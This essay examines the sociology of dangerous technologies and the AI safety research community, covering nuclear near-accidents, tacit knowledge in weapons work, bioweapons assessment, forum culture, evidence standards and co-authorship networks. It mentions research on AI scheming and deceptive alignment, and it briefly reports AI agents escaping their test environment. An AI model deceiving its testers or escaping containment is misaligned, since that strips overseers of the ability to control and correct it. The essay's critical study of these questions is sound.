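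High reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected. In their best-known fieldwork, they went to sea on US Navy aircraft carriers, with the Navy's cooperation, and watched the crews launch and land jets. Many sailors on a flight deck are very young, and the crew changes constantly. They found that when things got busy, decisions moved from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem, and that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the theory, lists the general features of such organisations: backup channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

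The theories are hard to test against each other because both can explain a good safety record. If an organisation has had no catastrophe, a high reliability theorist can credit its precautions, and Perrow can reply that its accident hasn't happened yet. The American nuclear arsenal is an extreme case because it has never started an accidental war, and such a war might leave nobody alive to resolve the question.

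Sagan got round this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near-accidents. He worked from documents in formerly classified archives, on episodes that included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. If high reliability theory were right, the records should show backups catching errors and commanders learning from them, whereas if Perrow were right, they should show some of the backups causing trouble themselves.

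At the American base at Thule, a safeguard against false alarms created a new way for one to happen. The base had a radar station to warn of a missile attack, and bombers circled overhead partly to check on it. If the station stopped transmitting, a bomber's crew could tell commanders whether an enemy had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. But a bomber could also have crashed into the station and cut off its signal, which could have looked like the start of a war.

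During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm at other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe. He gives three reasons in a conference abstract also titled *Limits of safety*. Backups often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. Failures spread quickly. The people who should learn from a near-accident also have interests to protect, which affects what they report. The book describes incomprehension, political manoeuvring and some cover-ups. Some of this was deliberate, unlike the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. A researcher at an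 AI company would have to be ready for both, and to read incident logs knowing that their contents depend partly on what people were willing to write down.

The evidence favours Perrow, but less clearly than it may seem, because none of these episodes led to war. Sagan's side can argue that individual common sense and luck prevented the worst, rather than the official safeguards. A high reliability theorist could answer that people with the sense and authority to drive onto a runway are exactly what the theory recommends. Settling this would require a count of near-accidents against safe operations, which nobody has for an organisation that keeps its failures secret.

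The carrier studies also have limits. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who are safety engineers, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Berkeley conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and finds out within seconds whether each one went well. In peacetime it can usually stop launching aircraft while it fixes a problem. A company about to release a model more capable than any before it has had much less practice.

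The value of studying AI companies depends partly on which theory is right. If careful organisations can run dangerous systems safely, sociologists can do important work by showing companies how to be careful. If the most dangerous systems will fail anyway, better habits only delay the failure, and the useful advice is to simplify the system, slow it down or not build it. Sagan's work also supports using sociologists to find near-accidents that an organisation has forgotten or hidden, so that outsiders can judge its record for themselves.

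The book won a prize from the American Political Science Association, and people who write about AI companies still draw on it, but no change in the handling of nuclear weapons can be traced to it. The two most obvious improvements, ending routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash and taking bombers off alert in 1991, both came before it was published.

### Knowledge that is not in the documents

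Gusterson had noticed that designers learned by apprenticeship. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, asked what that implies for the spread of nuclear weapons. Their 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), is about tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have not written down and perhaps cannot. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. Unlike explicit knowledge, which can be sent anywhere in a document, tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, and it can die out if nobody practises.

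MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991, without seeking or receiving security clearance. They asked how designers worked and what kinds of knowledge they used. Avoiding the features of particular weapons still left them plenty to talk about. A researcher who can't see an AI company's models or code could ask its staff similar questions, though staff with broadly worded confidentiality agreements may be less sure than weapons scientists about what they can't discuss.

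The designers said that neither theory nor computer programs could fully predict how a weapon would behave, and that they had to use judgement for the rest. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. When a factory found a scratch on a component, it asked the designers whether the scratch mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

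The designers had a motive to say so. Many of them opposed a test ban, and experts whose jobs are under threat tend to stress how much only they know. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this problem and looked for evidence that didn't depend on the designers' word.

Sociologists found evidence in the history of how the bomb spread that documents alone are not enough to copy a weapon quickly. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the project, but building a copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When the Soviet project's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The Americans, who had no earlier weapon to copy, had also underestimated the staff they would need. They planned a laboratory for a few dozen scientists,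 and within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Some of the evidence counts against the theory that the skill is hard to acquire. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every country that had tested a bomb seemed to have succeeded the first time, but North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned. Livermore's first tests failed even though it could read Los Alamos's files, but this was partly because it had chosen not to copy the older laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a new programme benefits from knowing that a bomb is possible, that it can hire people with relevant skills from civilian industry, and that they can't rule out an easier route to a crude weapon. They still regard control of nuclear materials as the main barrier.

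MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that much of the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons might be lost after a long enough break, perhaps two generations. A country could still rebuild the weapons, but it would have to reinvent some of what it needed, and others might notice in time. Their argument challenged the common claim among strategists that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons because the knowledge would always exist.

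Their interviews also illustrate the danger of losing experienced people. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. During the pause, designers, especially young ones, came to trust their computer programs more, as some of the older staff had left. When testing resumed, it showed that the programs had badly underestimated how weapons deteriorate with age. Similarly, a retired designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver. Staff at AI companies now accept large amounts of work from AI agents without reading all of it, so it would be worth studying whether the people who could spot mistakes still practise the skills they need to do so.

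The article's official influence is modest at best. It reached the public through a newspaper version, Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and scholars of disarmament still use the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The CIA's journal published Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in 2013, which shows interest in the question but not that any government revised an estimate.

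### Biological weapons and the people who assess them

Tacit knowledge matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because biological weapons require no equivalent of enriched uranium that governments can guard. If materials are easy to get and instructions are public, most of the remaining difficulty is in acquiring the skill to use them.

By the 2000s many officials expected "deskilling", in which automation and commercial kits let people with little training do what once took experts. The US government predicted in its 2009 strategy on biological threats that barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling. Kathleen Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), calls this view the "biotech revolution" model. She contrasts it with a "biotech evolution" model that sociologists had drawn from case studies, some of them 20 or 30 years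 long. In those cases a new biotechnology typically took about 35 years to become useful.

Vogel held a fellowship on chemical and biological weapons in 1998, and her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* came out 15 years later. It covers the Soviet anthrax programme, the mobile weapons laboratories that Iraq was supposed to have, and two experiments in synthetic genomics, according to Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk on the book. Vogel also interviewed people in the intelligence community, so she studied the people assessing the science as well as the science itself.

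One of the experiments alarmed Congress in 2002, when scientists in New York announced that they had made a virus from commercially available materials. Many people concluded that anyone who read the article could do the same. Vogel found that the work had depended on a skill the team had to learn through practice. Others who had the written protocol and free access to the materials, but not that skill, failed to repeat it. The second experiment took ten researchers several years, with help from three companies.

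Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote with Vogel in 2010 on the social context of biological weapons, came to a similar view from the history of weapons programmes. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, some of whom could talk only because their programmes had closed. She found that management mattered as much as individual skill. The Soviet programme had a great deal of money and thousands of staff, but secrecy kept its teams apart, so they struggled to learn from one another. A group that hides its work from the police or foreign spies has the same difficulty, so secrecy may make a programme less likely to succeed as well as harder to find.

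This research gives good reason to think that estimating the danger from a list of materials and published papers overstates it, but doesn't show by how much. Vogel's examples are few, and the successful ones come largely from commercial or academic science. A company needs a product that works reliably and sells, but a terrorist might be satisfied with something much cruder that works once. Vogel acknowledges that the long case studies concern commercial biotechnology and says only that the patterns may be common to the life sciences. Skills that were rare in 2002 may also be more common now.

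AI could further change how hard these weapons are to build, and the research on tacit knowledge suggests which capabilities to look for. On this account, a lack of written information was never the main obstacle, so a model that repeats textbooks adds little, but one that can work out why someone's experiment has failed might replace part of what an experienced colleague provides. Trials with people can show which of these a model is doing, and question-and-answer tests can't, but Ziosi and colleagues found that such trials are uncommon.

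Vogel had unusually good access to the intelligence agencies. In September 2012 she helped arrange a workshop in London where American and British scientists and social scientists met current and former intelligence officers. The CIA's journal published her criticism of how the agencies worked. A later article listed by the Wilson Center describes Vogel and her co-author as "participant-observers" of intelligence assessment. According to a CV at Arizona State University, she also wrote a 2025 book on intelligence failure with Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department.

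Evidence that the agencies did anything differently is much harder to find. Vogel proposed permanent teams that would combine social and technical analysis, and outside critics to challenge purely technical assessments. The government already had a standing panel of outside biologists, set up in 2006 under the director of national intelligence, but in 2013 she saw no sign that any historian or social scientist had joined it. The panel's members were hired through a scheme originally meant to bring social scientists into the CIA. In *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments* (2013), a study of how analysts handled controversial bird flu experiments, Vogel found that the analysts still lacked the resources to evaluate such work or to deal with the politics of expert advice. The agencies were willing to listen to a sociologist and publish her work, but no public evidence shows that they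 changed an estimate because of what she told them.

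## A study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge

Vogel studied the analysts who judged how easy biological weapons were becoming to make. The people who judge how dangerous AI could become deserve the same attention, since many of them work on safety at AI companies or advise governments. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined how this community formed and how it sustains itself.

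Ahmed told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had noticed the AI safety community at academic and industry events, where it was tightly knit but not mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving the community large sums through a charity called the Future Fund, and she wanted to know how the money would affect it. She asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. They answered that it would at least show how hype about AI leads people to build careers on beliefs they have barely questioned. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

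Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. It also draws on longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a moral priority, and on the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish them from "AI ethics" researchers, who focus on harms that AI already causes. Network studies of published papers also find a split between the two groups.

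The study covers four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Most of what happens at these sites is public writing. In the interview, Ahmed also mentions conversations, including with people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Public writing is good evidence of what a community recommends and rewards, but much weaker evidence of how a company's safety team argues over a release, because those arguments rarely reach a forum. According to Princeton CITP, the same group had a second project on the working practices of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values.

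### From conviction to knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on reducing the risk from AI. After taking a job building language models, the student spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student first takes up the moral question of how to do the most good. By the time they know enough to judge the technical claims, their career and friendships may depend on those claims.

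Forum members also decide who counts as an expert. The AI Alignment Forum is a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a site where many alignment researchers post. The journalist Celia Ford writes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. Career advisers affect status too. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone inside the field, complains that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours favours researchers over founders.

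*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) already listed forecasting as a common feature of the field. One popular forecast is "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked everyone in the room for theirs. There are no past cases from which to calculate p(doom), so a senator who hears 10% from one guest and 1% from another has mostly learned how worried each of them is, though the figures may sound like measurements. Still, people can compare numerical forecasts and score the ones about nearer events, which they can't do with phrases like "serious risk".

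*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a paper for a sociology conference, examines how technical experiments make the speculative risk of rogue AI "tangible". One method is the existence proof, in which researchers show that a model can misbehave by getting it to do so in a setting they have built. Showing that it will misbehave in ordinary use requires further evidence, and readers who already expect misbehavior may not notice when that evidence is missing. Citations can also overstate the evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls for much stricter standards in the field, yet lists a 2019 paper on "deceptive alignment" alongside a 2024 experiment as evidence that models may deceive their testers. The 2019 paper was theoretical and gave reasons to expect deception, but it didn't report any cases of it.

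The Future Fund's prize competition shows how a funder can define a question. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about AI. The fund assumed, for example, a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by losing control of AI, if AI with human-level general abilities arrived by 2070. Anyone whose analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000.

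The fund offered as much for arguments that lowered its estimate of the risk as for arguments that raised it, so it is hard to call the contest closed-minded. But entrants had to post or link their work on one of the community's forums, and the large prizes were for work that changed the fund's own probabilities, so a critic who thought human-level AI was a muddled idea had no obvious way to win one. After FTX collapsed, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid and suggested that entrants save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, another large funder.

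### One community or several

The evidence that this is a single community is strongest for funding and jobs. Ford reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors with ties to effective altruism also fund much of the training for new alignment researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had previously worked at OpenAI and was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when Ford wrote. So people from the same small pool work at a company, an outside evaluator and a government body that are supposed to check one another's work. Ford's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

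The community's political influence is harder to measure. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, treats a Senate group's roadmap, which has a section on guarding against AI risks, as a sign of the community's influence. But senators could have become concerned about those risks for other reasons, and evidence from Ahmed's four sites isn't enough to separate the community's influence from everything else that alarmed politicians after ChatGPT appeared.

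Ahmed also thinks the community hides some of its links. She and her colleagues saw forum users advise one another not to mention that something was related to effective altruism. Some computer science professors took Future Fund money to be released from teaching for a semester and thought of it as an ordinary grant. But Ford discloses, in an essay criticising the field, that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the field.

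It is less clear that people in the AI safety community share beliefs than that they share funders. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts how AI might go wrong and what the community should do. Many held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. However, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post on the same interviews, reports more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected. Some experts wanted the field to keep more distance from the leading AI companies and do more policy work. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion, so the sample probably overstates disagreement, but everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

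Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and is now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that many people at the companies either reject its vision of the future or don't know how close they are to it. A researcher who interviews a safety team therefore can't assume that its members share the views expressed on the forum. The community is more unified in its funding, training and meeting places than in its beliefs.

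### Whether the reasoning is weak

Showing how people came to believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. The physicists and biologists Knorr Cetina studied also had epistemic cultures, and they were excellent scientists. Ahmed and colleagues write that understanding the culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims", but the claims themselves still have to be evaluated.

Ahmed went further in the 2024 interview, warning that policymakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency" and losing time on speculative risks instead of working on problems with testable solutions. The question of priorities remains open, but one of those risks has looked less speculative since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. The escape was far from a catastrophe, but it was an early form of something people on the forums had worried about for years.

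Examining particular arguments gives better evidence of weak reasoning. Ford cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that people who are sincerely worried about AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as "rogue", as the ape researchers over-interpreted their animals' behaviour. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers. This does not show that any particular result is false, but it is a good reason for someone less worried to repeat the experiments.

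Navaie makes a subtler mistake, or at least invites one, by writing that because a model may hide unsafe behaviour from its testers, "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". This is correct in a narrow sense. A pass rules out the possibility that the model is openly unsafe, which raises the probability that it is deceptive, but also the probability that it is safe. If a failed test would have made people more worried overall, a pass must make them at least slightly less worried, so a community that grew more alarmed after either result would be reasoning badly.

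Arguments about AI risk sometimes use moral stakes in place of evidence. RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* describes a talk in which a speaker at the Australian National University argued that expected value gives "decisive reason" to assume that researchers who fear superintelligent AI are broadly correct. Expected value is the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. It can justify precautions against an unlikely disaster, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance without assuming that the house will burn down.

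Navaie also examined ten ordinary papers in a pilot study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limits seriously. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. The lack of cited checks also sounds worse than it is, because a new paper can cite a check on its central claim only if someone arranged one before publication. Researchers may have tested some of the claims later. The pilot also didn't compare these papers with mainstream AI papers, which Navaie says are rarely independently replicated either.

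Much of Ahmed's description would fit other young sciences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that definitions and standards are unsettled in all new fields, as researchers arrive with different methods. In 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own, so its researchers met at workshops held within larger conferences. People starting a field usually know one another, share a few funders and recruit students who find the subject exciting.

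Two features of the field are less typical. Members often join because they fear a catastrophe, so a result that makes AI look safer also weakens their reason for being there. The field's central prediction also concerns an event that has never happened. Physicists can expect an experiment to expose a wrong theory, but nobody can cause a catastrophe to test this prediction. A good outcome wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who had predicted disaster could say their warnings prevented it. For now, the evidence better supports the view that the field is close-knit and has some bad habits than the view that its main conclusions rest on bad reasoning.

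### Why the community works outside the journals

Safety researchers built their own institutions partly because universities didn't want them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

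Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI research. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to spend one of them revising a paper. Reviewers in computer science are also unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to do the job that a leading conference added a long warning against it. Machine learning researchers across the field now post papers online before review, so safety researchers are only somewhat unusual in doing so.

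Other reasons are less flattering. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that they didn't know how to write such papers, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, an answer that suggests insularity.

Members of the community have made this criticism themselves. Some of the 17 experts said the community's mistakes included insularity, too little independent thought, and support for leading AI companies that ended up contributing to a race. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think current work is on track to solve the problem or covers enough of the plausible approaches. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the effective altruism forum, recommends academic publishing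 as a way out of the movement's "filter bubble". Publishing this kind of self-criticism shows that the community isn't completely closed, though its members can admit a fault for years without correcting it.

Several readers who replied to Ford on Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One said that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and another said that most scholars at MATS, a large programme for new alignment researchers, publish at a main conference. Ford's figures partly support the first point, since applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. A reader also asked whether academia would do any better in a fair comparison, which neither Ford nor Ahmed attempts. But someone who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that the field has a "start-up mindset" and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

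### New rules for evidence

Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community decides what to believe, and in July 2026 Navaie proposed eight principles for how it should decide. Researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failed results, disclose funding and any special access to models, and match each claim to the strength of its evidence. For a major safety claim, they would also have to commission at least one independent team to try to refute the result.

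Researchers would have to do more when more is at stake. Someone exploring an idea would label guesses as guesses, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone whose claim will justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details or show them only to vetted outsiders, but a named committee would have to approve this, record its reasons and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie has tried the scoring system on eight papers, with good agreement between raters. Papers from every part of the field scored near zero on structured accounts of uncertainty, although nearly all the papers in the pilot discussed their limits in prose.

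The disclosure rule would address Ahmed's complaint about hidden funding, but the other rules would help less with insularity. An "independent" team could have the same donor and training as the first, and in a field this small it often would. When the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team could take the outside expert's seat on the withholding committee, although the more serious claims would still need a named external reviewer. The rules also apply only to research claims, whereas Ahmed's imagined student became convinced through a campus group, a book and a forum.

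The rules also require independent checks for some claims but not others. A claim that a method makes AI safer would need independent testing or replication. A claim that a model has begun to scheme, if used only to guide further research, would need an analysis plan, full reporting and the materials for replication, but not replication itself. This difference makes sense if false reassurance is the greater danger, but it does little to prevent over-interpretation, the fault that the comparison with ape research reveals.

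Adoption is the main obstacle. If only one laboratory followed the rules, it would publish more slowly and expose more of its failures than its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions would have to solve. Researchers who avoid journals because three months is too long to wait are unlikely to adopt the rules voluntarily.

### What "AI safety" should mean

Ahmed and colleagues use "AI safety" for a community with particular worries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the term should cover far more. Their definition, the Safety Conception, counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as terrorism and loss of control.

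Most safety researchers would probably accept the definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that these researchers don't follow it in practice. They tend to treat the field as concerned with catastrophe from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, so a privacy researcher would rarely count as a safety expert, on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account. The two ask which meaning it would be best for the term to have, rather than what it really means, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They conclude that the broad definition would lead people to judge each effort on its merits. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to work more closely together and to have a voice in political discussions of safety.

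The choice of definition affects who gets grants and invitations. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with a 2024 California bill aimed mainly at preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. But this looseness, Wang points out, also lets US officials present limits on chip exports to China as a safety measure, even if the resulting tension makes the world more dangerous.

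The best argument here for a broad definition of AI safety is that it would bring in people who notice different things. But it could make catastrophic risk easier to neglect. A company could move staff from testing for loss of control to filtering offensive language and truthfully report that its safety team was the same size. The distinction between catastrophic and lesser harms is also not always arbitrary. Navaie argues that an irreversible disaster calls for a different standard of evidence, because average performance reveals little about rare failures and nobody can learn by letting the worst one happen. Companies could accept the broad definition and still report separately on catastrophic risk.

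### What a shared blind spot could do

Suppose a company's safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same model about once in a thousand cases. If they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same papers and worry about the same scenarios, all three could miss it as often as once in ten. Sagan found the same weakness in the safeguards on nuclear weapons. Ford describes careers that move between companies, evaluators and government, which suggests that AI oversight could have the same problem, but nobody has measured how similar the reviewers' mistakes are.

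Shared enthusiasm can also draw too many people into one line of research. Many young researchers have gone into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the funders around them. If the method is less reliable than its supporters hope, a company could release a dangerous model because so many specialists trusted it. But the field can correct itself, as Google DeepMind did when it pulled back from some of its own work in this area.

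The community's most consequential shared belief may be that good people have to build powerful AI before bad people do. Torres argues that the leading companies grew out of the same movement that warns about extinction. If the belief is wrong, people who set out to reduce the risk have helped create a race, and their safety work makes that race more respectable. This mistake would matter more than an error in any particular test, and members who owe their jobs to the race are badly placed to notice it.

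On the other hand, shared conviction kept a small group working on these dangers for about a decade when most academics ignored them. Without it, companies might now have fewer people who know how to look for deception or loss of control. Warnings also travel faster between people who trust each other. An evaluator who finds something alarming can message a friend inside the company that day, whereas a stranger might wait weeks for a reply.

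Even a bias towards alarm may lower the risk. If the community tends to see danger where there is none, companies will delay some harmless models. That costs money and forgoes some of their benefits, but missing a real danger could do far more harm. However, each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss and takes staff time away from looking for real problems. Company pressure also encourages researchers to understate danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than for claims about its downsides. Overstated danger in forum posts and understated danger in company papers don't cancel out, because readers can't tell how large either error is.

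Social researchers could test for a shared blind spot by giving the same evidence about a model to a company's safety team, an outside evaluator and people trained in other fields, and comparing what each group misses. They would also need to watch safety researchers at work, as Spencer Kaplan has done, since forum posts can't show which doubts people raise and then drop.

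## Citation networks and surveys of AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community mainly through its public writing. Other researchers have counted its papers, mapped who co-authors them, and asked its members which methods they trust. Much of this work compares AI safety with AI ethics. If the two fields have little contact, safety teams at frontier laboratories may be missing methods that ethics researchers already use, such as auditing systems after release.

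Citations are hard to interpret as data for such a map because a researcher may cite a paper to build on it or to attack it. The two network studies below therefore use co-authorship, since co-authors have at least worked together.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Keywords alone matched too many irrelevant papers. The ethics list had a false-positive rate of 56% in a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, reported in the 2025 preprint. A language model therefore checked whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, and its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators on a small sample. This filtering left 6,442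 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list rather than the ethics list. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 meant a pure ethics paper, and anything in between meant a mixed one. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. They scored researchers the same way, across all their papers, and mapped the 4,564 who had written at least two papers.

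They then measured homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of links that join two people from the same field. Suppose a small network has ten links. Five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links are within a field, so overall homophily is 80%. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those are between two safety researchers, so homophily for safety is 71%. For ethics, it is three out of five, or 60%. The overall figure is higher than both because each field's figure leaves out the other field's internal links but still includes both cross-field links.

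The real network is quite similar:

| Homophily | Ten-link example | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 71% | 73.5% |
| Ethics | 60% | 68.2% |

Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates the divide between safety and ethics researchers. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, roughly half the links would stay within a field, rather than 83.1%. But part of that difference arises because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. If a fairness specialist and an alignment specialist wrote two safety papers together and published nothing else at these conferences, both would be labeled safety researchers, and their collaboration would count as evidence of separation. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired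 the links at random, but neither test corrects for this.

The authors in the network are also less specialised than the headline suggests, since 51% of them had a mixed record. Every link between safety and ethics must involve at least one of these people, because a paper can't be both pure safety and pure ethics. Some of the mixing may be an artefact, because "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. A policy paper about preventing an AI catastrophe could therefore count as mixed even if its author had no contact with ethics researchers.

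Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between AI safety and AI ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the share was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers throughout the network, whatever their field.

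Distances between researchers are similarly mixed evidence. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. In the preprint's appendix, the figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected this closely than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. The data support the idea of a close-knit safety field better than that of two opposing camps.

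*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students at Columbia University, is a smaller study that shows the role of companies more clearly. It maps 200 safety papers by 1,815 authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers in this set, but elite universities were much more central to the network, which suggests that the companies' researchers work mostly with one another. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had several affiliations, but they made up over 60% of the people on whom connections most depended. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career.

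The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and asked readers to check the list. One reader replied that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are, and the students agreed that this was possible. The map also leaves out safety work that companies do not publish, which may include much of what their leaders see before a release.

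### Shared problems and separate evidence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, searched 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers for problems that both fields work on, even if their members never meet. The ethics papers came from two conferences. The safety papers included preprints because safety researchers often publish that way; Roytburg and Miller had left preprints out. One of the two authors read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories.

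They found seven risks that both fields study:

- models whose workings nobody can explain
- poorly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- models that meet data unlike what they were trained on
- malicious use

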